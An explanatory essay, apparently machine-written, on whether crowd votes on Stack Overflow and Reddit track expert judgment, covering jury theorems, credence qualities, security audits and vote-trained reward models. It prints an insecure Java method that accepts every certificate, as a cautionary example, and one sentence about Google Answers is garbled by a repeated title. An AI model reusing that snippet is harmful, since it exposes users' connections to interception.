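# Popular Answers and Correct Answers: Crowd Approval and Expert Judgment in Online Advice

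## What votes record, what experts judge, and how the two are compared

Question-and-answer sites let people post questions, answer other people's and vote on the answers. Well-known examples include Stack Overflow, a site for programmers that opened in 2008, and Reddit, a general forum with topic communities called subreddits. Both sites use votes to sort answers, and developers of language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) have also used the votes as a record of what people prefer. Researchers have therefore asked to what extent the answers readers favour are also those that programmers, doctors or lawyers would call correct. *Crowd approval* is the favour readers show an answer through upvotes, likes, acceptance or a "best answer" choice. An *expert rating* is a judgment of an answer's correctness or safety by people qualified in the subject.

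Much of the evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where users now post few new questions. They posted about 207,000 in March 2014 and only 1,304 in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), so nearly all of the site's roughly 24 million questions are now several years old.

### One thread, two kinds of approval

A Stack Overflow user once asked for a fast and simple way to encrypt and decrypt text in the programming language Java. In 2011 the user accepted an answer that relied on DES, an old and insecure encryption method. Commenters later pointed out the weakness, and in 2013 someone posted a secure alternative. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) use the thread as an example in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, for which they checked 1,429 answers about Java security. An asker can run code like this, see it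 turn text into gibberish and back, and reasonably conclude that it works, but running it does not show whether an attacker could read the text. Security is here a *credence quality*, one that the user cannot verify even after following the advice.

Only the asker can accept an answer, but other users can vote on it. Stack Overflow long required 15 points of reputation to upvote and 125 to downvote. Under the rules that Chen and colleagues describe, a new user starts with one point and earns ten for each upvote on an answer, so two upvotes were enough to let a new user upvote other people's answers. The points could come from any topic, so someone who had earned them by answering questions about page layout could upvote answers about encryption. Stack Overflow (2025) has since opened voting to all users by giving "free votes" to those who have not yet earned the required reputation.

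An answer's *score* is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the *top answer* is the one with the highest score in its thread. A score of 40 can come from 40 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 240 upvotes and 200 downvotes, so the score alone doesn't show how many people voted each way. According to Stack Overflow's help page on voting, an upvote signals that a post is "interesting, well-researched, and useful", but the page also recommends upvoting to thank an author for the effort. A downvote can mean that the post contains wrong information, that its author researched it poorly, or that its author failed to communicate, and the vote doesn't record which.

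The *accepted answer* is the one the asker marked as having solved the problem or, as Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* puts it, the one that "worked for them personally". Some askers never return to accept an answer, and others leave the mark in place after a better answer arrives. Early in the site's life, Stack Overflow (2008) described acceptance as an informal thank-you and expected community votes to lift the best answer to the top. Acceptance is one person's report, usually made soon after trying the answer, while a score adds up over years the reactions of many people, most of whom may never have tried the advice.

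Reddit's rules give even less weight to correctness. Infinum's *Orbiting Around Reddit's Rating System* summarises them as telling users to upvote what contributes to the conversation and downvote what does not, although in practice users often downvote opinions they disagree with. Pew Research Center defines the votes as ways for users to indicate their opinion of a post or comment. The comments with the highest scores appear first by default, according to *What Is Reddit?*, a guide to the site.

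### How votes become a training target

To train a language model on votes, a developer takes two answers to the same question and labels the one with the higher score as preferred, usually with some correction for when each appeared. The two answers and their label form a *preference pair*. The developer uses many thousands of these pairs to train a *reward model*, a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a number that is higher for the kind of answer voters liked. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to raise its scores. The quantity that a developer trains a model to increase is its *training target*. None of these steps requires anyone to check whether an answer is correct. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset contains 385,000 such pairs from Reddit, and its creators warn that the preferred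 response is "not necessarily the more factual one".

### Measures of divergence

*Top-pick agreement* is the share of threads in which the crowd's favourite answer is also the experts' favourite. It should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. In a thread with k answers, a random pick matches the experts' favourite with probability 1/k, so 50% agreement is no better than chance with two answers but twice the chance level with four. When threads have different numbers of answers, the right baseline is the average of 1/k over all threads. Ties for the experts' highest rating raise the baseline, because a random pick can then match any of the tied answers.

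*Rank correlation* measures how far two orderings of all the answers in a thread agree. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, a thread might have four answers, which experts have rated from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Answer | Score | Rank by score | Expert rating | Rank by experts | Difference in rank, squared |
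|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The usual formula, Spearman's, is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of answers and S is the sum of the squared differences. Here S is 6 and n is 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The two orderings agree moderately, but the crowd's favourite is only third among the experts. If the experts had instead rated the same four answers 5, 1, 3 and 4, they would have shared the crowd's favourite, but the rank correlation would have fallen to 0.2.

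A developer who turned this thread into preference pairs would get six. Four would have the labels the experts would have chosen. The other two would rank A above B and A above C, and both errors would train the reward model to favour answers like A.

Some studies sort answers into correct and incorrect and compare the mean scores of the two groups. The result can depend heavily on the lowest rating that experts count as correct. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, the correct answers in the table (B and C) have a mean score of 10.5 and the incorrect ones a mean of 21, so voters seem to prefer incorrect answers. If a 3 also counts, A becomes a correct answer, and the mean for correct answers is about 20, far above the score of 2 for D, the only incorrect answer left.

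Means are also sensitive to a few very popular answers. In the data of Chen and colleagues, insecure answers had a mean score of 14 and secure ones a mean of 5, but this gap alone does not establish that voters generally favoured insecure code. Chen and colleagues also ran a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores and so gives no extra weight to extremely high ones. The p-value was 0.97, meaning that if the two groups did not differ, chance alone would produce a difference in ranks at least as large 97 times in 100. This suggests that the scores did not help readers tell secure code from insecure code.

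### Top answers and whole threads

Having experts grade only the top answers requires the least work. Suppose doctors check the top answer in each of 200 health threads and find 160 of them, or 80%, correct. That figure is what matters to a reader who is about to follow the first answer on the page, but it doesn't show whether voting helped, because the doctors didn't check the lower answers. If 80% of those are also correct, the reader could do just as well by picking one at random. If only 40% are correct, the voters raised better answers to the top, and if 95% are, they raised worse ones.

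To tell them apart, experts have to grade whole threads, or at least a sample of the answers that voters passed over, and preferably without seeing the scores. This multiplies the cost, since a thread with four answers takes four expert ratings instead of one. Comparisons between sites leave the same gap. *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (2008), for instance, reports that *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (2008) 

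include price: answers from Google Answers, which charged a fee, were typically better than those from free sites. That finding ranks the sites, and leaves open whether voters on any one of them could pick out its better answers.

### Within threads and across threads

Researchers can also pool answers from many threads and correlate all the scores with all the expert ratings, but the result may be badly misleading. For example, a busy thread might have two answers with scores of 200 and 150 and expert ratings of 4 and 5, while a quiet thread has two answers with scores of 6 and 4 and ratings of 1 and 2. The rank correlation across all four answers is 0.6, but within each thread it is -1, because voters gave the higher score to the answer that experts rated lower.

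The pooled figure mostly reflects how many people saw each thread. This problem affects the Java security data, where threads with insecure answers averaged about 36,600 views, compared with 18,700 for threads with secure ones, so the insecure answers had more potential voters.

Only the correlation within threads matters for training, because a preference pair always contains two answers to the same question. The standard method predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are the reward model's numbers for the two answers. The prediction depends only on the difference between a and b, so it stays the same if a popular question adds ten points to both. In the imagined threads above, a developer would get two preference pairs, both with the wrong label, despite the pooled correlation of 0.6.

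Most threads are short, so the correlation within any one of them is weak evidence. With two answers, it can only be 1 or -1, barring ties. With four answers, nine of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation of 0.4 or more, so a crowd that voted at random would match or exceed the example in the table more than a third of the time. Researchers therefore need to average over many threads. Even then, the scores don't reflect independent opinions, because early answers gather more votes and voters can see how others voted.

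### Expert agreement as a limit

Experts make mistakes and disagree. *Expert agreement* is how often independent experts give the same verdict on the same answer, and it limits what any comparison with votes can show. Suppose two doctors each judge 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). A crowd that was right every time would match either doctor on only 90%, and a careless reader might mistake the doctor's errors on the other 10% for the crowd's.

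A similar limit applies to correlations. If the ratings of two equally reliable experts correlate at 0.5, even a perfect crowd would correlate with one of them at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Averaging the ratings of three such experts would raise the limit to about 0.87. A correlation of 0.4 between votes and a single expert is therefore stronger evidence against the crowd when experts nearly always agree with each other than when they barely agree.

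High agreement can arise by chance. Two raters who each call nine in ten answers correct at random, without reading them, will agree 82% of the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. These two raters would have a kappa of zero.

Fixed rules are another way to get consistent verdicts. Chen and colleagues labelled code as insecure if it met any item on a list of known faults, and discussed the cases they were unsure about. They gave no figure for how often independent experts would have agreed with their labels, and acknowledged that some code they labelled secure might have faults missing from the list. Some of the insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used functions that, they say, researchers found broken only in 2011 and 2012. Experts in 2019 could fairly rate such an answer unsafe to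 copy, but the people who upvoted it in 2009 were not necessarily careless.

### Correctness and the other qualities of an answer

A low correlation between votes and expert ratings may mean that voters cannot recognise a correct answer, or that they were voting on something else. The guidance for companies in Stack Internal's *Why is voting important?* recommends upvoting posts that "show research effort and are useful and clear", and an answer can have all these qualities and still be wrong.

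*Correctness* concerns whether an answer's claims are true and its advice does what it should. *Clarity* is how easily the intended reader can understand the answer, *empathy* is how far it responds to the reader's feelings and situation, and *usefulness* is how far it helps the reader do what they wanted to do. Usefulness is the easiest of these to confuse with correctness. For example, one common piece of insecure Java code makes a program trust any server it connects to, without checking the server's identity. This removes an error that had stopped the program from connecting, and Chen and colleagues think many users voted for the code mainly because it was simple and got rid of the error. It did solve their immediate problem, but they were poorly placed to judge the security risk it created.

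A *lay rater* is someone who judges answers without professional training in the subject. Lay raters may well be better than experts at judging some qualities. A cardiologist can say whether advice about chest pain is safe, but a frightened patient knows better whether it was understandable or kind. People who work in a field can also be lay raters on parts of it. Most people who vote on Stack Overflow write programs, but many of them are lay raters on security questions.

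Users can also miss errors that are not credence qualities, because they may not check an answer even when they can. In *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!*, Lundblad (2019) admits to a bug in a 2010 answer whose code converts a number of bytes into readable text such as "123.5 MB". Anyone could have compared its output with the right figure, but programmers still copied it more than any other snippet on the site.

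Some questions have no correct answer. Stack Overflow was for years the place for what the company calls a "single right answer", but in February 2026 it extended its experiment with open-ended, opinion-based questions to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026). If programmers vote for one code editor and an expert prefers another, neither is wrong, and a rank correlation between their preferences would measure only a difference in taste.

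## Theory: when a majority of readers picks the right answer

Voting can find a correct answer even when no single voter is very reliable. The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785, for a group that chooses by majority between two options, one correct and one incorrect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet's *jury theorem* assumes that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that voters are independent, so one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, among groups of odd size, which cannot tie, larger groups are right more often than smaller ones. The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

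### Eleven independent voters

Suppose 11 readers compare two answers and vote independently, each with a probability of 0.6 of choosing the correct one. The majority is right when at least six vote correctly. The probability that exactly k readers vote correctly is C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k readers out of 11. Adding this up from k = 6 to k = 11 gives a probability of 0.753 that the majority is right. If each reader's probability is 0.4 instead, the majority's probability falls to 0.247.

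| Probability that each voter is right | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |

In a large group, the share of correct votes settles close to each voter's probability of being right, so whether the majority is right depends on whether that probability is above or below one half. If each reader is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a crowd of 101 is right far less often than a single reader.

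An online thread often has more than two answers, and readers can upvote several or none. With four answers, readers who are purely guessing spread their votes across all of them, so the correct one can win with as little as 30% of the votes.

### A few experts among many others

Voters also differ in how much they know. Suppose 101 people choose between two answers. Ten are experts who are always right, and the other 91 toss a coin. The majority is still right about 85% of the time, because the guesses largely cancel out and the experts' votes usually decide the result. If the other 91 are instead right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 19% of the time. Random guessing therefore lowers the majority's accuracy much less than a slight lean towards the wrong answer does.

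With enough guessers, though, even random votes outweigh the experts' votes. Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, proved an upper limit on the majority's accuracy under these conditions. By their formula, when there are ten experts, about 6,400 guessers are enough to keep it at 55% or less. With 20 experts, it would take four times as many guessers.

Kawase and colleagues also analysed answers that 45 workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform had given to 36 difficult medical questions, each with four options. The majority choice was right on 67% of the questions, while the best single worker got 92%. They then looked for workers who agreed with one another unusually often, reasoning that people who know the answer will agree and people who guess will agree only by chance. A majority vote among these workers alone was right 97% of the time. However,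 the method requires each person's answers to many questions, which a reader looking at a score doesn't have. It could also fail if the non-experts shared a misconception, because they would then agree with one another too.

### When voters make the same mistake

If readers of a health forum have all picked up the belief that antibiotics cure colds, they could make the same mistake even if they vote in secret and have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences "common causes". They can be evidence, concepts or even noise or heat that affects everyone's judgment, and they tend to make voters right or wrong together.

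Suppose each reader has a 0.7 probability of being right on three questions out of four, but a widespread misconception lowers it to 0.3 on the fourth. Each reader is still right 60% of the time on average, as in the first example, but a majority of 11 is right about 71% of the time, slightly less than before. The difference is much greater for large crowds, which get nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong. Their accuracy never rises above 75%, while the accuracy of independent voters approaches 100%.

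Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more general theorem. They allow for misleading questions, provided that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones, and conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Large crowds are better on average across all questions, but on the misleading questions in the example, 11 readers choose correctly about 8% of the time and 101 readers almost never do. A wide margin of votes is therefore good evidence that readers agree, but they may agree because the answer is plainly correct or because nearly everyone shares the same false belief. Voters who can see the current score may also copy each other, an effect that experiments have measured.

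### What a reader can check

Whether readers favour the correct answer depends partly on how well they can tell that it is correct. Economists have classified the qualities of goods and services by when buyers can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before buying, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers through use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after use. *Has the web transformed experience goods into search goods?* (Nakayama, Sutcliffe and Wan, 2010) gives cameras as an example of search goods, cars of experience goods and vitamins of credence goods. Most products, like most advice, have a mixture of these qualities.

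| Advice | What a reader can check at once | What following it may reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Length and readability | Whether it runs and gives the right output | Security faults, and errors on inputs nobody tried |
| A diagnosis | Clarity and kindness | Whether the symptoms ease | Whether they would have eased anyway |
| A limitation period | Whether it gives a definite deadline | Whether a court accepts the claim | Whether the deadline was right, if the reader filed early or never filed |
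| A savings plan | Fees and simplicity | The balance years later | Whether another plan would have suited the saver better |

A good outcome may be poor evidence that the advice was good. Emons points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that a patient may feel just as well after an unnecessary appendix removal as after a necessary one. A bad outcome can mislead too, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was healthy at the last check-up.

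Errors about legal deadlines can go unnoticed for a different reason. A limitation period is the time within which someone must bring a legal claim. Suppose an answer gives three years where the law allows two. A reader who files after one year never notices the mistake, and one who files after two and a half years discovers it too late. Both may have upvoted the answer long before then.

Voters who don't try the advice can't judge its experience qualities directly. If they haven't run a piece of code, they can only judge it by reading it or by relying on comments from people who have run it. Klein suggested in 1998 that the Web would turn experience goods into search goods, partly because consumers could share what they had learned, but Nakayama and colleagues found no clear shift of this kind in earlier surveys or their own. Reports from other users help even less with credence qualities,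 because those users can't judge these qualities either.

People may also be slow to recognise credence qualities. In two of the surveys that Nakayama and colleagues reviewed, students rated dozens of goods and services but placed only social work, psychotherapy and flu vaccination between experience and credence. The researchers think this may be because consumers find it hard to admit that some qualities are unknown to them. If the researchers are right, readers will often vote on answers they cannot judge when they would do better to abstain.

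### Choosing between two experts

A reader who cannot judge the advice might try to judge the people who gave it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could have good reason to trust one expert over another when the two disagree. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or none worth relying on. Goldman lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

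Voters can read the arguments in the thread, but many of an expert's statements are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other has no reply, which Goldman accepts as some evidence of greater expertise. But the two answerers may never argue with each other. The voter may then have to judge by how fluent and assured each answer sounds, which Goldman warns is not a true sign of expertise.

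The voters behind a score may be neither expert nor independent, even though the score looks like agreement from other experts. Goldman uses probability theory to show why independence matters. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and then learns that someone has upvoted it who is three times as likely to upvote a correct answer as an incorrect one. The reader should now be 75% confident in the answer. A second upvote from an equally accurate and independent voter would raise this to 90%. But if the second voter copies the first 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct, the extra vote is equally likely in both cases, so the reader's confidence should stay at 75%, even after a thousand more votes from people who copy in the same way.

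Reputation points resemble an appraisal of expertise, but other readers award them, and they may have nothing to do with the topic. Answerers' interests can matter a great deal but are hard to detect when they use pseudonyms. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

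Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the town that day can see whether there is one. Someone who makes many such predictions correctly must know something that others don't, and a novice can recognise this without becoming an astronomer. Programmers can build up a similar record, because readers can run their earlier code. This is much harder for someone who diagnoses strangers online, because the strangers may not report back or know whether the diagnosis was right, so readers have the least evidence about answerers in the subjects where they most need it.

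The alternative is for novices to try to settle the disputed issue themselves, which *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes as extremely unpromising. Yet readers attempt this when they vote on whether an answer is correct.

### A simple model of a vote

Readers who cannot see whether an answer is correct can still see whether it is clear and how it makes them feel. Suppose that an answer's appeal to a reader is a weighted sum:

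appeal = 0.6 × perceived correctness + 0.2 × clarity + 0.2 × comfort

Comfort means how reassuring the answer is. The reader cares three times as much about correctness as about either of the other qualities, and votes for the answer with the greater appeal. Suppose someone asks about a mole that has changed shape. Answer A correctly tells them to see a doctor soon because it could be cancer. Answer B tells them moles change all the time and there is nothing to worry about. Each quality has a value from 0 to 10, and readers who cannot tell how correct an answer is assume a correctness of 5 for both.

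| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Comfort | Appeal if correctness is visible | Appeal if correctness is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: see a doctor | 9 | 6 | 2 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| B: nothing to worry about | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

Answer A wins easily if readers can see which advice is correct, but B wins if they cannot, even though the readers' priorities are the same in both cases. If readers perceive only a fraction v of the true difference in correctness, A's lead is 4.2v − 1.6, so A wins only if v is above about 0.38.

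Urging readers to care more about correctness would not help much. If they perceive a tenth of the difference in correctness and give clarity and comfort equal weight, A wins only when correctness gets more than 85% of the total weight. If they perceive none of the difference, A cannot win under any weighting.

Readers differ in what they notice and how much weight they give it, so some would prefer A. But if 60% prefer B and readers vote independently, Condorcet's calculation applies. Most readers in a group of 11 would choose A about 25% of the time, and most in a group of 101 would do so about 2% of the time. A developer who used these votes as a training target would partly be training the model to reassure people.

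The weights and values are invented, and people may not trade off qualities this way. Some readers might reject any medical answer that seemed risky, however comforting it was. Others might take clarity as a sign of correctness, which would increase B's lead.

Readers who prefer comforting answers can also end up picking correct ones. Most headaches are harmless, so a reassuring answer about a headache is usually right, and readers might upvote it for the reassurance without knowing whether it is right. If doctors agreed with the votes on a set of questions like this, that would not show that the voters could recognise good medical advice.

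### Where approval should track correctness

If this account is right, crowd approval should track expert ratings most closely where readers can try the advice, get feedback quickly and see any errors. Meeting only one or two of these conditions may not be enough. For example, readers can easily try insecure code and get quick results, but they don't see its faults. They can see when a savings plan has lost money, but perhaps only after 20 years.

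Researchers can test this on a single programming site, where votes within a thread should have a higher rank correlation with ratings of whether the code works than with ratings of whether it is secure. This is a fairer test than comparing a programming site with a health forum, which would differ in voters as well as subject. Clarity and comfort should also predict scores better where correctness is harder to see. Votes from people who have tried an answer should be more accurate than votes from people who have only read it, except on credence qualities. If lay readers were as good at picking safe drug advice as at picking working code, this would count heavily against the theory. In some experiments, groups of lay people do match experts.

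A more basic objection is that many voters in specialist communities are not lay people. Whether something is a credence quality depends on who is judging it. A cryptographer may see a security fault just by reading the code, which makes security a search quality for that reader. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, similarly note that patients with medical training may be able to tell whether they need a treatment. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. If most of the people voting on encryption answers were cryptographers, a larger crowd would probably be an advantage, even though most programmers could not judge the answers.

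The strength of this objection depends on who votes in each thread, and votes are usually anonymous. Experts may make up most of the voters in an obscure thread but only a small minority in a popular one that attracts readers from outside the field, and their votes count no more than anyone else's. A specialist community's top answers might also be good simply because experts write most of the answers there. Researchers can check this only by grading the lower-ranked answers too.

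## Audits of popular programming answers

If the theory is right, votes on Stack Overflow should be a better guide to whether code works than to whether it is secure. Several teams have audited the site by judging code against a fixed standard, using answers that users had already posted and voted on. Most of them compared the results with votes or acceptance.

### How Chen and colleagues sampled and labelled code

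Chen and colleagues, whose data on Java security supplied several earlier examples, started from more than 40 million Stack Overflow posts. They kept answers to questions with relevant tags, such as "android" or "cryptography", and used a program to pick out code that called a security library. This left 25,855 snippets, too many to read, so they used a second program to sort 8,690 of them into 2,657 groups of near-copies. They read all of these, discarded almost two-thirds as irrelevant to security, and judged the rest against a list of known faults from earlier research.

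| Area | Examples of faults on the list | Insecure share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (SSL/TLS) | Accepting any certificate; using a TLS version below 1.1 | 70% |
| Encryption with one shared key | The DES method; a key written into the code | 46% |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits | 6% |
| Hashing, which turns data into a short fingerprint | MD5 or SHA-1 for passwords and signatures | 29% |
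| Random numbers | A fixed starting value, which makes the numbers predictable | 48% |

An answer counted as insecure if it contained even one faulty snippet. The sample had 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones (45%).

The share of forum code found to be insecure depends heavily on which code researchers examine. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a systematic review, covers four studies of forum code in which between 48% and 90% of snippets misused a security library. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, found only 99 vulnerable snippets among 72,483, but they reviewed code of every kind, and most code has little to do with security.

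### Code that accepts any certificate

The largest group of insecure duplicates contained 32 near-copies of the code, mentioned earlier, that makes a program trust any server. When a program opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a digital document that vouches for its identity. Java then runs a method called checkServerTrusted, which should raise an error if there is something wrong with the certificate. The popular answer replaces this method with an empty one:

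```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
    // empty, so every certificate passes
}
```

A typical asker has a server whose certificate no recognised authority has signed, so Java blocks the connection and the program stops with an error. Once the asker pastes in the empty method, the error disappears and the data arrives. The connection is still encrypted, so it would look secure even to someone who inspected the traffic. But an attacker on the same network can now present their own certificate, pose as the server and read everything the program sends. The asker's test doesn't reveal this because it doesn't include an attacker. The asker could fix the error safely by getting a certificate from a recognised authority or by making the program accept only the server's existing certificate, but both take more work.

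Askers accepted 13 of the 32 answers. Only one answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, and six others had comments about the weakness. The remaining 25 had no warning or comment about it.

The largest group of secure duplicates contained 65 answers about logging in to Facebook from an Android app. Most were relevant to the question but didn't solve the problem, and askers accepted only 18 of the 65. The difference in acceptance, 41% against 28%, could easily be due to chance, but it is consistent with askers accepting whatever gets rid of the error.

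### Did voters prefer insecure answers?

The insecure answers had a higher mean score (14 against 5), but the two groups hardly differed in rank. The rank test implies that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen secure answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen insecure one about half the time. With samples of this size, the true figure is probably between 47% and 53%, or in a somewhat wider range if near-copies attract similar votes.

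A small number of very popular answers must therefore account for most of the gap in means. The 644 insecure answers had about 5,800 more points in total than they would have had with a mean of 5, and 20 answers with an extra 290 points each would account for that difference. Votes on Stack Overflow are uneven enough for this to happen. Wang, German and colleagues, in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users’ expertise?*, studied 93,053 users with at least 1,000 reputation points. At the median, 35% of a user's answers had earned no points, while the best answer had earned 12% of the user's total. One answer they mention had 27,928 upvotes, which would have raised the mean of the insecure answers by 43 points if it had been among them.

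Age probably explains little of the gap between typical answers. The insecure answers were only slightly older. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the secure answer was newer about 53% of the time. Age could still matter for a few early answers that have collected votes for a decade. The larger audience for insecure answers matters more. Per 1,000 views, insecure answers received about 0.38 points and secure answers about 0.27, a much smaller gap than the one between their mean scores.

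The mix of topics doesn't explain the gap either, because insecure answers had the higher mean score in all five areas. However, the difference in ranks was statistically significant only for random numbers, where insecure answers averaged 21 and secure answers averaged 1. That area had only about 30 answers, and five such tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive if there are no real differences.

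The sample may be a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues left out every answer whose code had no near-copy, and the answers they included had more views than those they left out. The copies also aren't independent evidence, since 32 versions of the same empty method count as 32 insecure answers.

In an earlier audit, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) collected security-related code from answers about Android, whether or not it had duplicates. Two reviewers labelled 1,360 distinct snippets by similar criteria, with a third helping to settle disagreements, and found 420 insecure. Secure answers had a mean score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4, but the insecure answers again had almost twice as many views, so they received about half as many points per view. This comparison is also flawed, because the secure group included several hundred snippets that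 had nothing to do with security.

The two audits suggest that a high score is weak evidence that code is secure, but they don't show that voters prefer insecure code. Neither team compared the scores of answers within the same thread, so the audits also can't show how often a thread contained a safer answer than the top one.

### Accepted answers and trusted users

Of the 536 accepted answers in the Java sample, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so a reader who relied on the accepted mark would have been about as likely to choose a secure answer as one who ignored it.

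Reputation may be slightly more informative. Stack Overflow calls users with at least 20,000 reputation points "trusted users". Chen and colleagues report in their abstract and results that 34% of these users' posts (71 of 208) were insecure. They give 36% (26 of 72) in their introduction and 38% in another version of the abstract. They don't explain the differences, but all three figures are below the 45% for the whole sample.

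If the count of 208 is right, everyone else posted 573 insecure answers out of 1,221, or 47%. A gap of 13 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance if the posts were independent, but some users posted the same code several times. Chen and colleagues conclude that readers cannot rely on reputation. This is reasonable advice, because a reader who copied only from trusted users would still have got insecure code about a third of the time. But in their data, these users seem to have done somewhat better than others.

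Reputation isn't a better guide partly because users can earn it in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that 13.8% of the users they studied had earned most of their points by asking questions. Users can also earn points in other subjects. One user in the Java sample, an Android expert with 17,700 points who ranked in the top 2% of the site, had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without realising it. Another, with 27,700 points, had shown one asker how to use a secure mode of encryption and another how to use an insecure one, because those were the modes they had asked about. The second answer didn't mention the weakness.

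### From answers to apps

Insecure code does more damage if people copy it. Fischer and colleagues trained a classifier on their labelled snippets and applied it to code from both questions and answers about Android. They then searched for the snippets in 1.3 million free apps from Google Play. They found at least one insecure snippet in 196,403 apps, and 180,388 of those contained the certificate code.

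These figures probably overstate how much of the code came from popular answers. An empty method contains almost nothing to compare, so the researchers identified this snippet by the names of its methods. The count would therefore also include developers who wrote an empty check themselves or copied one from elsewhere. In addition, 198,347 apps contained code that matched a snippet in a question, while 40,786 contained code that matched one in an answer. People often post code in a question because it doesn't work, and a vote for the question isn't an endorsement of the code.

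Fischer and colleagues also checked whether other users had warned about the insecure code. Insecure answers with a warning had a mean score of 15.5, and those without one had a mean of 6.2. Both figures are higher than the mean of 4.4 for insecure answers, so they must describe a different set of answers, probably only those with snippets that the researchers found in apps.

Voters didn't necessarily ignore the warnings, because popular answers may have been more likely to attract them. Answers with warnings averaged about 16,500 views, compared with 10,000 for the others, so they had more readers who might spot a problem. The averages show that a warning and a high score often go together, but not how many of the votes came before the warning. An expert who notices a fault can take only one point off the score. The explanation stays in a comment, so a developer who trains a model on the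 scores alone would leave it out.

### Misused programming interfaces

Code can also fail because it uses a library carelessly. An *API*, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which a program uses a library or other software. Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, built a tool that analysed more than 380,000 Java projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and identified how programmers usually call an API. The tool then checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts against these patterns and flagged 31% for departing from them. A flagged post might, for example, open a file without checking that it exists, or never close it.

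The standard is itself partly a crowd's opinion, because it starts from what most programmers do. The researchers tried to guard against common bad habits by using only the 180 patterns, out of 245, that they could confirm in official documentation. Two of them read 400 of the flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program if someone reused the code unchanged. If that proportion holds for all the flagged posts, about 22% of the posts in the study had a fault of this kind, rather than the 31% that were flagged. Chuniversiteit, a blog that summarises software research, reports that 76% of the misuses were likely to cause a crash.

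Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues conclude that accepted or upvoted posts are not necessarily more reliable than others. According to Pereira's (2018) slides on the paper, the tool flagged 29% of these posts and 34% of the rest. With so many posts, a five-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so approval did track reliability to a small extent. But it was of limited use to readers, because someone who copied code only from accepted or upvoted posts would have avoided about one in seven of the flagged posts they would otherwise have used.

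### Obsolete answers

Some answers have gone out of date. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched comments for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date", and found 52,177 answers with such a comment. In a sample they checked by hand, the comment was right about three-quarters of the time.

Users had left 58.4% of the comments within 24 hours of the answer, so the researchers infer that more than half of the answers were probably out of date when posted. But the timing of the comments may partly reflect when people read answers closely. The asker and rival answerers look at a new answer, while one that goes out of date five years later may never get a comment.

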